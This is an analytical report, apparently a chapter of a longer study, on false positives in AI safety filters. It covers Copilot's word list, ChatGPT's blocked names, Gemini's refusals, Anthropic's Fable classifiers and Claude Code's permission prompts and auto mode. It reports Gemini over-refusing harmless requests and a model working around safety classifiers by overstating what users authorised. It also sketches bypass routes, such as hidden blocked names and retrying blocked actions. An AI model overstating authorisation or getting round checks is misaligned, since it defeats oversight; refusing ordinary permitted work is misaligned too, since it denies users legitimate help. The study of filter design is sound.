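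GitHub had stored the list as hashes, codes that a mathematical function computes from each word. A program can hash the words in a text and compare the results with the list, so the list needn't contain readable words. But hashing can't keep ordinary words secret for long, because anyone can hash a whole dictionary and look for matches.

Programmers noticed the filter when Copilot stopped suggesting code. In *Copilot stops working on gender*, a discussion on GitHub's site, one reported that this happened in code containing "gender" or "sex" and called it "unexpected and undocumented". Another worked in fashion, where a program has to record customers' age and gender. These programmers were only using the words to name data, and some suggested getting around the filter by choosing different names.

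GitHub's documentation now describes a system that scans prompts and responses for harmful, offensive or insecure content. This description would at least give programmers a possible explanation when suggestions stop.

### The names that stopped ChatGPT

The ChatGPT filter that blocked "David Mayer" in late 2024 also blocked at least five other names. Ars Technica's *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why* (2024) traces the filter to Brian Hood, an Australian mayor. ChatGPT had generated false statements that Hood went to prison for bribery, when he had exposed the misconduct. Hood threatened to sue, and in April 2023 OpenAI agreed to filter out the statements.

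To block only false statements about Hood, a filter would have to distinguish them from true ones. OpenAI's filter blocked his name, so ChatGPT couldn't make true statements about him either, or help anyone else called Brian Hood. A teacher with a student named David Mayer couldn't have used ChatGPT to sort a class list. The name did not cause errors in OpenAI's service for software developers, which suggests the company added the filter only to the chatbot.

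404 Media's *Not Just 'David Mayer'* describes tests in which a blocked name anywhere in a prompt ended the ChatGPT conversation. Roundabout ways of asking for the name failed too, probably because the filter also checked the answer. The prompt engineer Riley Goodside showed that an attacker could stop ChatGPT by putting a blocked name in faint lettering inside an image, and the user might never learn why. Someone could similarly add a blocked name to a web page to keep ChatGPT from reading the page.

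OpenAI unblocked "David Mayer" within days but left the other names blocked at the time. The company told the New York Times that ChatGPT may withhold information about people to protect their privacy, but it wouldn't discuss individual cases (reprinted in Deccan Herald as *Why wouldn't ChatGPT say this dead professor's name?*). Jonathan Turley, a law professor about whom ChatGPT had invented a sexual harassment scandal, complained of being falsely accused and then "effectively erased". Jonathan Zittrain, another law professor on the list, had never asked to be blocked.

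The reasons given for blocking most of the names are guesses. Techdirt's *The Curious Case Of ChatGPT's Banned Names* disputes Ars Technica's claim to know them, and the Ars Technica reporter replied that OpenAI had never contested the story. The article also discusses the late theatre historian David Mayer, who had faced a similar problem for years. A Chechen rebel had used his name as an alias, and after it appeared on a terrorist watch list, the historian had trouble with travel and payments. OpenAI wouldn't say whether that was connected to ChatGPT's block on the name.

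### Gemini in 2026

Users of Google's Gemini app complained in 2026 that it had begun to refuse harmless requests after an update in late August. The evidence is user reports collected by The AI Downside, a blog that doesn't name its writers, in *Gemini's Stricter Filters Are Refusing Harmless Prompts* (2026). According to these reports, the app blocked fiction that mentioned blood and treated a question about converting a document to Markdown, a simple text format, as a "security risk". The blog also says, citing an app-tracking site, that the app's rating in Google's Play Store fell from 4.66 to 3.86 stars.

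User reports can show that such mistakes happen but not how often, since people whose requests succeed have no reason to post. The blog also gives two dates, 9 August and 9 September, for a user's 26 tests of Gemini's filters, which are one of its main pieces of evidence. The August date is more likely because the blog published the article on 8 September. In that case, the tests came before the update and can't show what it changed.

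The users believed that individual words set off the filter, but they couldn't see how it worked. The app reportedly told one person to "step away from the screen", which sounds more like the model's own over-refusal than a filter's error message. Google describes its adjustable filters as classifiers in *Understand and configure safety settings*, its Firebase instructions for app developers. Classifiers and trained models can also put too much weight on a single word.

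By contrast, Google has loosened its default filters for developers who build on Gemini. In early 2025, Firebase's *Understand and use safety settings* said that, by default, the adjustable filters blocked content with a medium or high probability of being unsafe. Google's *Safety settings* now says that these filters, which cover categories such as harassment and sexually explicit content, are off by default for Gemini 2.5 and later models, citing "the model's inherent safety". Developers can't turn off the protections against the worst harms, such as danger to children, and Google still lists "blocklist" as a reason for rejecting a request.

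Google is in effect saying that training has made part of the filtering unnecessary. There is also a practical argument for this, since Google Cloud's *Safety and content filters* explains that blocking a response gives the model no feedback, so the model may produce the same kind of response next time. But Google's explanation doesn't include refusal rates, and the model may now refuse the harmless requests that the filter used to block. Some developers also reported that Google's testing site erased answers even after they had turned blocking off, possibly because of the fixed protections.

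### Did foolish mistakes cost trust?

Coverity's makers found that silly false warnings discredit the whole analyzer. The closest parallel is AI Dungeon, a game made by Latitude, which admitted in 2023 that its decisions "broke their trust in us". The game's Play Store rating, once as high as 4.8, fell to 2.6 within about three weeks. Some players said they had cancelled their subscriptions. The chat server of a new rival, NovelAI, grew from zero to more than 6,000 members in a few days, before the company had a product to test.

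These numbers probably overstate the loss. The 4.8 was a peak, and angry players set out to lower the rating. Joining a chat server is free, and the new members may have kept playing AI Dungeon.

The false positives were also only one of the causes. Many players objected mainly to strangers reading their stories, and even a filter that made no mistakes would have sent some private stories to Latitude's staff. One player accepted the ban on sexual content involving minors but feared that the company would keep adding to it. Still, the false positives made these other complaints worse, because each one gave staff a reason to open an innocent person's story. One player who no longer trusted the filter saw no justification for the reviews, calling the "broken algorithm" a "poor excuse to invade my privacy".

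Coverity's makers also found that people who distrust an analyzer dismiss its correct warnings. These cases don't show whether people who distrust a filter do the same, because nobody measured how users reacted to correct blocks.

Copilot's users complained and reworded their code, and ChatGPT's users mostly treated the blocked names as a puzzle. There is little sign that either group left. A programmer whose suggestions stop can type the next line by hand, and few people need to ask about Brian Hood. AI Dungeon's filter, however, interrupted what its players mainly came to do, and they knew a replacement was coming. The ChatGPT case does support Coverity's warning about results that people don't understand. While OpenAI gave no explanation, users came up with their own, and one conspiracy forum on Reddit soon had five threads about David Mayer.

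## Claude Fable 5: safety classifiers with a wide margin

Unlike word lists, the filters that Anthropic released with Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 consider context, but the company deliberately set them to block many requests that were probably harmless. Fable 5 was the most capable model Anthropic had made generally available, and the company feared that people would use it for cyberattacks or biological weapons, so it chose to launch with overly broad filters and narrow them later.

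### The June launch

Classifiers check every request to Fable 5. If they detect possible misuse, an older model (Claude Opus 4.8 at launch) answers instead, and the user sees a notice about the switch. Anthropic called this fallback "a far better experience than an outright refusal". The classifiers also check everything else the model reads, including files, web search results and saved memories, so text someone else wrote can trigger a fallback.

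The launch announcement listed three areas for the classifiers: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (using Claude's answers to train a rival model). The cybersecurity classifiers covered a broad range of offensive work and some tasks that both attackers and defenders do, such as searching for vulnerabilities.

The filter was broader still in biology. Classifiers on earlier Claude models had blocked only a narrow set of questions about biological weapons. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company intentionally blocked almost all biology queries to Fable 5 because helpful and harmful research can look the same. For example, to develop captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, scientists isolated toxic parts of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. Someone who wanted the toxin to harm people could describe the work in the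 same words.

Anthropic deliberately blocks some requests that are probably harmless, and calls these requests a "safety margin". Blocking them lets the filter catch more harmful requests disguised as ordinary ones.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the margin also helps protect against jailbreaks. Many jailbreaks get only slightly past a filter's boundary, so if the filter blocks a wide band of harmless requests, they reach only harmless material. Before the launch, outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours in a bug bounty without finding a universal jailbreak, a prompt that unlocks a whole range of forbidden behaviour. The UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief first test.

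Anthropic reported that the classifiers triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average, but they triggered readily on biology questions. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* reports that asking Fable "What is protein?" the day after the launch led to a downgrade to Opus. The same question soon got a normal answer. Even Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher who had just joined Anthropic, called the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy".

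### Hidden limits on AI development

A fourth safeguard appeared only in the system card, Anthropic's 319-page report on its safety tests. If a request seemed aimed at developing leading AI models, for example by building the infrastructure to train them, Anthropic would weaken Fable's answer without telling the user. In *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) quotes the passage, in which Anthropic explains that its terms already banned using Claude to build competing models and that a technical limit would also stop people who ignore the terms.

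Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, but AI researchers were furious within hours. Goldman (2026) collected their reactions in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*. Nathan Lambert, who develops open models, called the policy "appalling", and Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, called it "secret sabotage". Jeremy Howard, who runs the research group Fast AI, objected that Anthropic would go on using its best model for its own AI research while hindering everyone else's. The day after the launch, Anthropic apologised for "the wrong tradeoff" and promised to make the safeguard visible. Flagged requests would now fall back to Opus 4.8, as those in cybersecurity and biology already did.

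Anthropic explained that people can probe a visible filter by changing a request until the notice stops appearing, so the filter has to be robust, which takes time (also reproduced in Willison, 2026, *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*). A hidden filter gives them no such signal, so Anthropic could aim it more narrowly and release it sooner, with very few false positives. When the company made the safeguard visible, it warned that users might see more false positives.

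So the version with fewer mistakes caused the greater loss of trust. Part of the anger was about whether Anthropic had the right to restrict AI research at all, but the secrecy also did damage by giving users a reason to doubt every disappointing answer. If 5% of Fable's ordinary answers are poor, and Anthropic weakens another 0.03% enough to make them poor, only about 1 poor answer in 170 is deliberate. But for a researcher who triggers the safeguard with 10% of requests, more than two-thirds of the poor answers are deliberate. Neither the researcher nor a typical user can tell which answers were weakened, so they can't report the ones that were weakened by mistake.

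Lambert's newsletter, Interconnects, supports this reading. *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* describes the visible filters as frustrating but well within Anthropic's rights, and the hidden limits as the damaging part.

### From July to November

Three days after the launch, the US government put export controls on Fable 5 because of a reported bypass, and Anthropic withdrew the model everywhere until 1 July. Anthropic then restored it with a new cybersecurity classifier, which blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The company acknowledged that the new classifier would flag more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, but didn't say how many more.

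In August, Anthropic updated its biology filter, which depends on written rules, like the Constitutional Classifiers of 2025. The company rewrote the rules to describe harmless uses in much more detail and asked internal and outside experts to comment. It then produced new training examples from the revised rules, retrained the classifier, and checked that it still generally caught harmful and dual-use research (research that could help or harm).

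Raising the threshold lets through more harmless requests, but also more harmful ones with similar scores. Rewriting the rules can avoid that second effect. If the new examples train the classifier to distinguish a question about a blood test from one about growing a virus, the first question gets a lower score and the second keeps its high one. Anthropic appears to have both rewritten the rules and raised the threshold, since it describes a classifier that is better at subtle differences and a boundary that has moved to allow more.

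In Anthropic's tests, the update cut biology-related fallbacks, both correct and mistaken, by about 85%. People asking about symptoms, lab results or school biology should have noticed a large difference, but a virologist would have noticed little, because virology, toxicology and molecular design still triggered a fallback, by then to the newer Opus 5.

Fable 5.1 followed on 1 September. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported 85% fewer interventions in biology and roughly 60% fewer in cybersecurity for some users. The biology figure probably repeats the August improvement, because Fable 5.1 launched with the same biology safeguards as Fable 5. The Rundown AI's *Fable 5.1 restarts frontier competition with fewer interruptions and new cost tradeoffs* describes the cybersecurity figure as the average reduction per session in Claude Code, Anthropic's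 programming agent.

According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, the cybersecurity filter uses the two-stage design of the company's later Constitutional Classifiers. The first stage sends anything related to cybersecurity to the second, and the system combines the results of both to decide whether to block. Anthropic weighted the training data towards long tasks by AI agents because these make widespread abuse possible.

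The company also changed one of its rules. Fable 5.1 may search for vulnerabilities in source code, which programmers write, but not in compiled programs, the form in which companies usually distribute software. Defenders normally have their software's source code and attackers often don't, so the form of the code is a rough indication of whether a user is defending or attacking. This doesn't work for open-source software, because anyone can read its source code.

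To test the new filter on defensive work, Anthropic sampled cybersecurity sessions from Opus 4.7 and 4.8 and had a language model pick out those that were purely defensive. Fable 5.1 blocked significantly fewer of them than Fable 5, though more than Opus 5. Anthropic kept a wide margin because the new model was better at hacking.

Fable 5.2, released on 9 November, still has a filter in each of these areas. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* sets out what happens to a flagged request:

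| Subject of the request | Result |
|---|---|
| Offensive cybersecurity | Opus 4.8 answers |
| Dual-use biology and chemistry | Opus 5 answers |
| A narrow set of tasks in developing leading AI models | Opus 5 answers |
| Extracting the model's private reasoning | No model answers |

Anthropic still advises against using Fable for professional biology research, and tells people who work in cybersecurity to expect frequent fallbacks.

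### Comparison with Anthropic's earlier classifiers

| Filter | Published rate |
|---|---|
| Early Constitutional Classifiers (2025) | Refused about 44% of ordinary traffic |
| Improved version (2025) | Raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points |
| Two-stage version (2026) | Refused 0.05% of harmless queries |
| Fable 5 at launch (2026) | Triggered in under 5% of sessions |

Fable's figure counts sessions, while the 0.05% in the row above counts queries, so the hundredfold difference between them is misleading. If a session contains 20 harmless queries and each has a 0.05% chance of being refused, about 1% of sessions will include a refusal. The true gap may therefore be closer to fivefold. It could be wider if refusals cluster in the same sessions, since a person who asks one question about biology will often ask several.

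The earlier classifiers covered a narrow range of weapons questions, while Fable's covered most of biology and chemistry and much of cybersecurity. Most of the increase in Fable's rate probably came from the decision to block more subjects, so the higher rate doesn't show that Anthropic's classifiers had become less accurate.

The wide margin affects what counts as a mistake. Anthropic's system card defines false positives as uses that "the classifier is not intended to block". Suppose a university virologist asks Fable how a virus enters a cell, and the classifier fires. This report would call the block a false positive because the request is harmless. Under Anthropic's definition, the block is correct if the classifier is intended to cover virology. A company using this definition can report very few false positives while its filter blocks nearly everything an honest specialist asks.

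### The case for a wide margin

Anthropic doesn't present its reasoning as a formula, but the argument has the same form as the threshold rule in the Coverity case. Let p be the chance that a request is an attempt at misuse, L the harm that the misuse would cause, and c the cost of wrongly blocking an honest user. Since p is tiny, blocking costs about c per request and prevents pL of harm on average. It makes sense if

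pL > c, or p > c/L

Suppose a million people ask Fable about some technique in biology and ten of them mean harm, so p is 1 in 100,000. If each misuse would do $10 million of damage and each wrong block costs an honest user $10 in lost time and quality, blocking all requests costs $10 million and prevents $100 million of damage. The filter is worth having even though only one block in 100,000 is correct.

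If the harm is severe enough, the pL rule therefore justifies blocking at almost any precision, including levels that Google would never allow for a compiler error.

But honest users bear the burden c, while the public avoids the harm L. Even when the total strongly favours blocking, a blocked biologist may have no personal reason to accept it.

Fallback strengthens the case by reducing c, perhaps from $10 to $1, because the biologist gets a slightly worse answer from Opus instead of none. Anthropic adds that the alternative was to withhold Fable from everyone for weeks or months while it improved the classifier. A biologist who gets Opus is no worse off than if Anthropic had waited, but one who pays for Fable will probably compare the answer with what other customers get.

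### Harm that the block doesn't prevent

The main reply to this argument is that L should include only the harm that the block prevents. People whom Fable turns away can use another model, and if that model is good enough, the harm happens anyway. Let s be the share of the harm that the block really prevents. The rule becomes

psL > c

In the example, suppose that misusers can do 95% of the damage with other models, so that s is 5%:

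| | Cost to honest users | Harm prevented if s = 100% | Harm prevented if s = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal (c = $10) | $10 million | $100 million | $5 million |
| Fallback (c = $1) | $1 million | $100 million | $5 million |

A refusal now costs twice what it saves, while a fallback is still worth its cost. Below 1%, neither would be.

In the bypass reported in June, s seems to have been close to zero. Amazon's researchers got Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and, for one of them, to write code showing how to exploit it. Anthropic found that many less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could write the same demonstration, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. By the rule, blocking this technique prevented almost no harm and gave programmers more false alarms. Anthropic considered the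 behaviour routine defensive work. It built the new classifier with the government while the export controls were in force, so getting the model back to its customers was probably a large part of the benefit.

Biology may be different, because Anthropic's assessments found that Fable 5 could give a malicious user capabilities available nowhere else. That would make s high for the most dangerous tasks, though it can't ever have been high for "What is protein?" But s falls when another company releases an equally capable model without such filters, so a margin that is right at launch can be too wide a few months later.

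Using fallback to reduce c also has a drawback, which is that when Opus is almost as good as Fable at a task, misusers lose as little as honest users do. If Opus is much worse, the fallback hinders misusers but also greatly hinders honest specialists. Fallback therefore helps most where honest users ask easy questions and misusers need answers to difficult ones. This is roughly true of medicine, where most people want to understand a test result. It is less true of cybersecurity, where a defender may need exactly the same skill as an attacker.

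In cybersecurity, c can also include harm to other people. If the filter stops a programmer from fixing a security hole in a shop's website, the shop's customers may be harmed.

None of these quantities is known accurately. If p is a hundred times smaller than in the example, even a fallback only breaks even at s = 100%. The rule is most useful for showing what people disagree about. Anthropic's case rests mainly on L being enormous, and its critics' case rests mainly on s being small.

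### What blocked users can do

A user who gets a fallback can edit the message and try Fable again. Anthropic recommends this but warns that the original request can trigger another fallback if it is still in the conversation. If the user doesn't switch back, the conversation stays with Opus, so one mistaken fallback can affect an hour of work.

Users can also turn off automatic switching. The classifiers still run, but a flagged request then pauses the conversation, and the user chooses whether to reword the request or send it to a weaker model. Automatic switching is off by default for software companies that build on Claude through its API. Unless a company sets it up, its customers get no answer from Claude when a classifier flags a request.

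A wrong block can also cost money. To make coordinated attacks more expensive, Anthropic charges for requests that its biology, distillation and AI-development classifiers stop before the answer begins. It says these areas had the lowest false positive rates as of September. It doesn't charge for cybersecurity requests stopped at that stage, because wrong blocks are more common there.

People with a professional need can ask for fewer restrictions. Claude Mythos is the same underlying model as Fable with some of the safeguards relaxed. At first Anthropic offered it only to a small group of security partners. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that by November organisations could apply through two schemes, the Cyber Verification Program and the Life Sciences Verification Program. Verification lowers p in the formula. A question about viral proteins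 is much less likely to be an attempt at misuse if it comes from a laboratory Anthropic has vetted, so the same L and c no longer justify a block. The main risks are that someone steals a verified account or that a vetted employee is malicious.

Verification also burdens applicants. In the blog post *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026), techtipsy, an engineer, describes asking Claude Code to look for security problems in his own product. It found one with a one-line fix, but then a safeguard stopped the work. He decided against the Cyber Verification Program because it meant waiting several working days, showing an identity document and giving up any exemption from data storage, with no guarantee of approval. He instead used GLM 5.3, an open-weight model hosted in the EU, which confirmed the problem and helped him fix it.

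His complaint covers two kinds of block. Anthropic classes repairing a known vulnerability as harmless, so blocking that was a mistake by the company's own rules. He also wanted to check whether published attack code would work against his service. That is close to building an exploit, which Anthropic blocks on purpose, so a more accurate classifier wouldn't help him.

Occasionally the AI agent gets around the filter for the user. When Anthropic monitored its own staff's use of Mythos 5.1, it found cases in which the model worked around safety classifiers or faulty permission checks to finish the user's task, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. These and similar incidents made up less than 0.01% of the outputs it monitored.

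### Does fallback make a wrong block tolerable?

The public figures measure how often the classifiers fire, but not how many people reworded a request, accepted Opus's answer or left. The only evidence of those reactions comes from individual accounts. Techtipsy moved one job to another model. Joseph Perla, who founded a company that routes requests between AI models, told Axios that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the interventions. Perla presumably hears from many developers, but his business benefits when they use several models.

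Anthropic's own behaviour may be better evidence. The company said in June that fallback was much better than refusal, but it evidently thought customers minded fallbacks, because it spent the summer reducing them and advertised the reductions with its next model.

This is what we would expect from a check that blocks people and is often wrong, judging by Google's experience. Anthropic turned its filter on before removing the false alarms, so its customers ran into them, while Google removes them from a compiler check before turning it on. Fallback seems to have made the false alarms less annoying, but not to have brought such a filter within Google's limits.

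Facebook's experience suggests that people accept an interruption more easily if it comes while they are working on the problem and gives them a next step. Fallback does both, because Opus answers in the same conversation. Opus's answer to the question about protein was probably as good as Fable's, and the only real harm was some irritation. Fallback doesn't help a programmer whose request Opus also blocks. The weaker models are gaining filters too. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, Opus 5.5, which is better at biology than Opus 5, has biology classifiers similar to Fable's and hands flagged requests down to Opus 5.

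Data on who turns off automatic switching could provide some of the missing evidence. People who turn it off after a fallback would apparently rather reword their request than accept an answer from Opus. If many honest users turned it off, and fewer did after each improvement to the classifiers, Anthropic would know that fallback was a poor substitute for a more accurate filter. If hardly anyone turned it off, and blocked users stayed as long as similar users who were never blocked, the fallback would have made the classifiers' mistakes tolerable.

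## Claude Code: permission prompts that users almost always approve

Fable 5's classifiers decide which requests to block, but the programming agent Claude Code long left most such decisions to the user. Claude Code runs commands on the user's computer, where a wrong command can delete files or send a password to a stranger. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, the agent's default in March 2026 was to ask for approval before writing any file or running any shell command (a typed instruction to the operating system).

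### A question before each action

A permission prompt shows the user what Claude Code is about to do. The user can approve the action, refuse it, or approve it and tell Claude Code not to ask about similar actions again. Work stops until the user answers, as it does when a filter blocks a request. In other respects it is more like an analyzer's warning, because the user makes the final decision and can dismiss the prompt with one key, without reading it.

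An analyzer warns about code that looks wrong, whereas Claude Code asked for approval for whole types of action, whether or not they were dangerous. A check that flags every shell command has a recall and a false positive rate of 100%, so its likelihood ratio is 1 and a flag gives the user no information about whether the command is dangerous. Its precision equals the base rate, so if 1 command in 1,000 is dangerous, 1 prompt in 1,000 is for a dangerous command.

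Reading the prompt doesn't always help either. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) studied 290 public reports about agents misusing their access to files and found that uninformative prompts played a part in 31. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it runs whatever code the script contains.

### Approving 97% of prompts

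Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported in March 2026 that users approved 93% of permission prompts. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* put the figure at 97% and suggested that many users were approving by reflex.

The approval rate alone can't prove that, because most commands are safe. If 1 in 1,000 is dangerous, a user who read every prompt and never made a mistake would approve 99.9% of them. Users refused 3%, or 30 in 1,000, so on that assumption most refusals were for other reasons, such as a command being harmless but unnecessary. The rise from 93% to 97% could mean that users had become less careful, or that newer models proposed fewer bad commands.

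Approving prompts without reading them can be sensible. Suppose one command in 1,000 is dangerous and each prompt takes 15 seconds to read properly. Reading all 1,000 prompts takes 250 minutes, so by the threshold rule from the Coverity case, it is worthwhile only if catching the dangerous command saves more than about four hours. Losing a company's customer database would be far worse than losing four hours, but losing a file that the developer can restore from a backup would not.

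Many users do seem to adjust their attention in this way. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 107 software practitioners about permission prompts. About 77% said they checked requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges more closely than others, and 31% said they were more careful at work than on personal projects.

Users don't approve everything Claude Code proposes. Before a large task, the agent can present a plan, and users reject 39% of these plans. A rejection doesn't necessarily mean the plan was dangerous, because rejecting a plan is the normal way to ask for changes. But it shows that people readily say no when asked what they want, especially at a natural pause, which fits Facebook's experience with the timing of warnings.

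*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers. Their most common reasons for stepping in while an agent worked were that it had misunderstood the task (65%) or chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54%). Only 34% had stepped in because it was about to run a risky command. Some users may supervise the work as a whole instead of each step. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code* describes an Anthropic study in which experienced users approved fewer individual actions but interrupted the agent more often.

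### Signs of habit

Still, 21% of the practitioners in Salerno and colleagues' survey said they approved prompts by default, and 34% said they had become less careful over time, while 48% said they read prompts carefully. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something".

Wu and colleagues asked developers about seven types of action, from installing software to reading files that contain passwords, and found that 64% often approved at least one type without close review. Among developers who carefully reviewed the code their agents wrote, the figure was 61%, compared with 67% for everyone else, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Reviewing code can miss harmful actions, because a command can delete a database or leak a password without leaving any trace in the code.

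Knowing about the risks didn't seem to make developers more careful. Among those who had heard of a security or privacy problem with agents, 70% often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of the rest. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. That adjustment matters because heavy users probably hear of more problems and also approve more prompts.

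People may also grow less careful when they review an agent's finished code. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code changes by AI agents. Between the first and second half of each person's reviews, the overall approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%. Reviewers also wrote about a fifth fewer comments per review in their latest reviews than in their earliest. The study couldn't rule out that these changes happened because the agents' code improved.

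### One dangerous command

To test whether people read permission prompts, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company. The testers knew only that they were taking part in a coding study, and they used Claude Code in a test environment. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did no damage because the displayed command never ran.

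Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused. Anthropic also gave the same commands to auto mode, a classifier that approves or blocks the agent's actions in place of the user, and it blocked 89%. The published figures are enough to fill in this table:

| | Tester refused | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Classifier allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

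The testers caught only 6 of the 116 commands that the classifier missed. If Claude Code had stopped every command that either the testers or the classifier refused, it would have stopped 89.6% of the commands, compared with 89.0% for the classifier alone. Prompts that people approve by habit therefore add almost nothing to a good classifier.

Testers also refused a smaller share of dangerous commands as sessions went on, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This supports the prediction from the Coverity case that people who have seen many false alarms are more likely to ignore correct ones, although tiredness may have contributed. Testers who approve quickly may also get through more prompts, so the group that reached 50 may have been less careful from the start.

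The 13.6% figure probably understates how careful people are with their own work. The testers had no project or customers to protect, so a deleted file would not have harmed them, and the benefit of catching a dangerous command, as the threshold rule defines it, was close to zero. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the result, because it sells the agent and people can use an agent for longer if it doesn't keep stopping to ask.

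People did much better in an independent experiment. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through a day of errands. Seven of its 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying an airport lounge pass. The 34 participants who had to decide whether to approve each action blocked 59.6% of the overreaching ones.

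Several differences could explain the gap. Yan's participants saw 18 prompts in a few minutes, so they had little time to form a habit, and seven of those prompts deserved a second look. The prompts described each action in plain language, while Claude Code shows the command. The actions also differed. Most participants approved an unrequested call to the airport to confirm a flight, which many people would welcome, but nobody wants a clearly dangerous command.

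Anthropic also had a model grade real user sessions for harm, using sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged. A serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose the mode themselves, and some switch to manual approval for their riskiest work. In *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), a collection of customer accounts on Anthropic's site, an engineer at the software company Gusto describes doing this for changes to live systems. Such sessions give an agent more opportunity to do serious harm, whoever approves its actions.

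In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a blog post on the announcement, Willison (2026) accepted that asking people to approve every few steps doesn't keep them safe. But he pointed out that the classifier still let through 11% of the dangerous commands, and he wanted more independent confirmation of Anthropic's security claims.

### A classifier in place of the user

Auto mode became the default for new sessions on most of Anthropic's plans in August 2026. Like Anthropic's later Constitutional Classifiers, it has a quick first stage that leans towards blocking and a slower second stage that reasons about whatever the first flags.

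On 10,000 real actions by agents working for Anthropic's staff, the first stage alone wrongly flagged 8.5% of the harmless ones. Adding the second stage reduced that to 0.4%, but the classifier then missed more of the actions it should have stopped. The full system missed 17% of the 52 real cases Anthropic had collected of agents doing more than their users had authorized. With so few cases, the true share could plausibly be anywhere between about 9% and 30%.

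In the cases it missed, the classifier usually recognized the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user might ask the agent to "clean up" a proposed code change, and the agent might overwrite the shared record of earlier versions. Such cases are harder to judge than the clearly dangerous commands in the experiment, so 17% is probably a better guide than 11% to how often the classifier misses an agent going too far in trying to help. Independent tests have produced worse results than Anthropic's, although *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) ran the classifier on another company's model.

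Anthropic acknowledges that switching to auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who reviews every action carefully. The surveys suggest that many users don't review actions this carefully.

A false positive rate of 0.4% sounds low, but an agent can take hundreds of actions in one task. If the classifier checks 200 harmless actions and its mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one wrong block is

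1 − 0.996²⁰⁰ ≈ 55%

With the first stage alone, the user could expect about 17 wrong blocks in the same task.

If each wrong block ended the session, more than half of such tasks would fail, and few people would use auto mode. Instead, the classifier returns its decision to the agent, which looks for a safer way to do the same thing. After a wrong block, the agent usually has to retry once, and the user may not notice, so people can tolerate an error rate far above Google's limit for compiler errors.

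As in AI Dungeon, repeated attempts raise the chance of getting past the filter. If the classifier misses 17% of overstepping actions and an agent tries three versions of such an action, the chance that at least one version gets through could be as high as 1 − 0.83³, or about 43%. Anthropic instructs the agent not to work around a block. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

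Wrong blocks often share a cause, so three can occur in a row, which would almost never happen if the mistakes were independent. Anthropic's current user guide, *Permission modes*, says that repeated blocks usually mean the classifier lacks information about the systems at the user's company. For example, it may treat the company's own storage as external and block every attempt to save a file there. Telling the classifier which systems to trust can prevent all of those mistakes.

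Users have more reason to read a prompt if they see one only when the classifier flags an action. Suppose again that 1 action in 1,000 is dangerous, and that the classifier catches 83% of these and wrongly flags 0.4% of the rest. By the precision formula, about 17% of its flags are correct. Spending 15 seconds reading each prompt is then worthwhile if catching a dangerous action saves more than about a minute and a half. When Claude Code prompted for every action, catching one had to save more than about four hours.

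It is uncertain whether people would pay more attention. In another part of Yan's experiment, a model approved eight of the 18 actions and sent the other ten to the participants, including all seven that the user hadn't requested. These participants blocked 53.9% of the unrequested actions, no more than those who had to review all 18. But 18 prompts may have been too few for the people who reviewed them all to tire of them.

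### Testing the suppression prediction

We predicted from the suppression case that users will often silence more than the warning in front of them, and that their exemptions will outlast their purpose, as suppression comments often do. Claude Code is a good test because users can exempt a single command, a family of commands or everything.

By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets the agent run certain shell commands without asking. Anthropic said that share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. 62% of users had at some point turned the prompts off or chosen "don't ask again" for a shell command, and 25% of interactive sessions began with the prompts off.

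Silencing is therefore about as common here as among developers who use analyzers, roughly two-thirds of whom suppressed warnings in the Microsoft survey. The big difference is in how much people silence, since most of the suppression comments that Hu and colleagues studied covered only a line or block. In Claude Code, 5% of users had a rule that allowed any shell command at all, and another 43% had a rule for a whole programming language, such as every command that starts with "python". Anthropic considers the two kinds essentially equivalent, because a Python program can delete files or send them elsewhere just as a shell command can. (The announcement doesn't make clear whether these are shares of all active users or only of those with allow-rules. In the second case, about 24% of active users had a rule this broad.)

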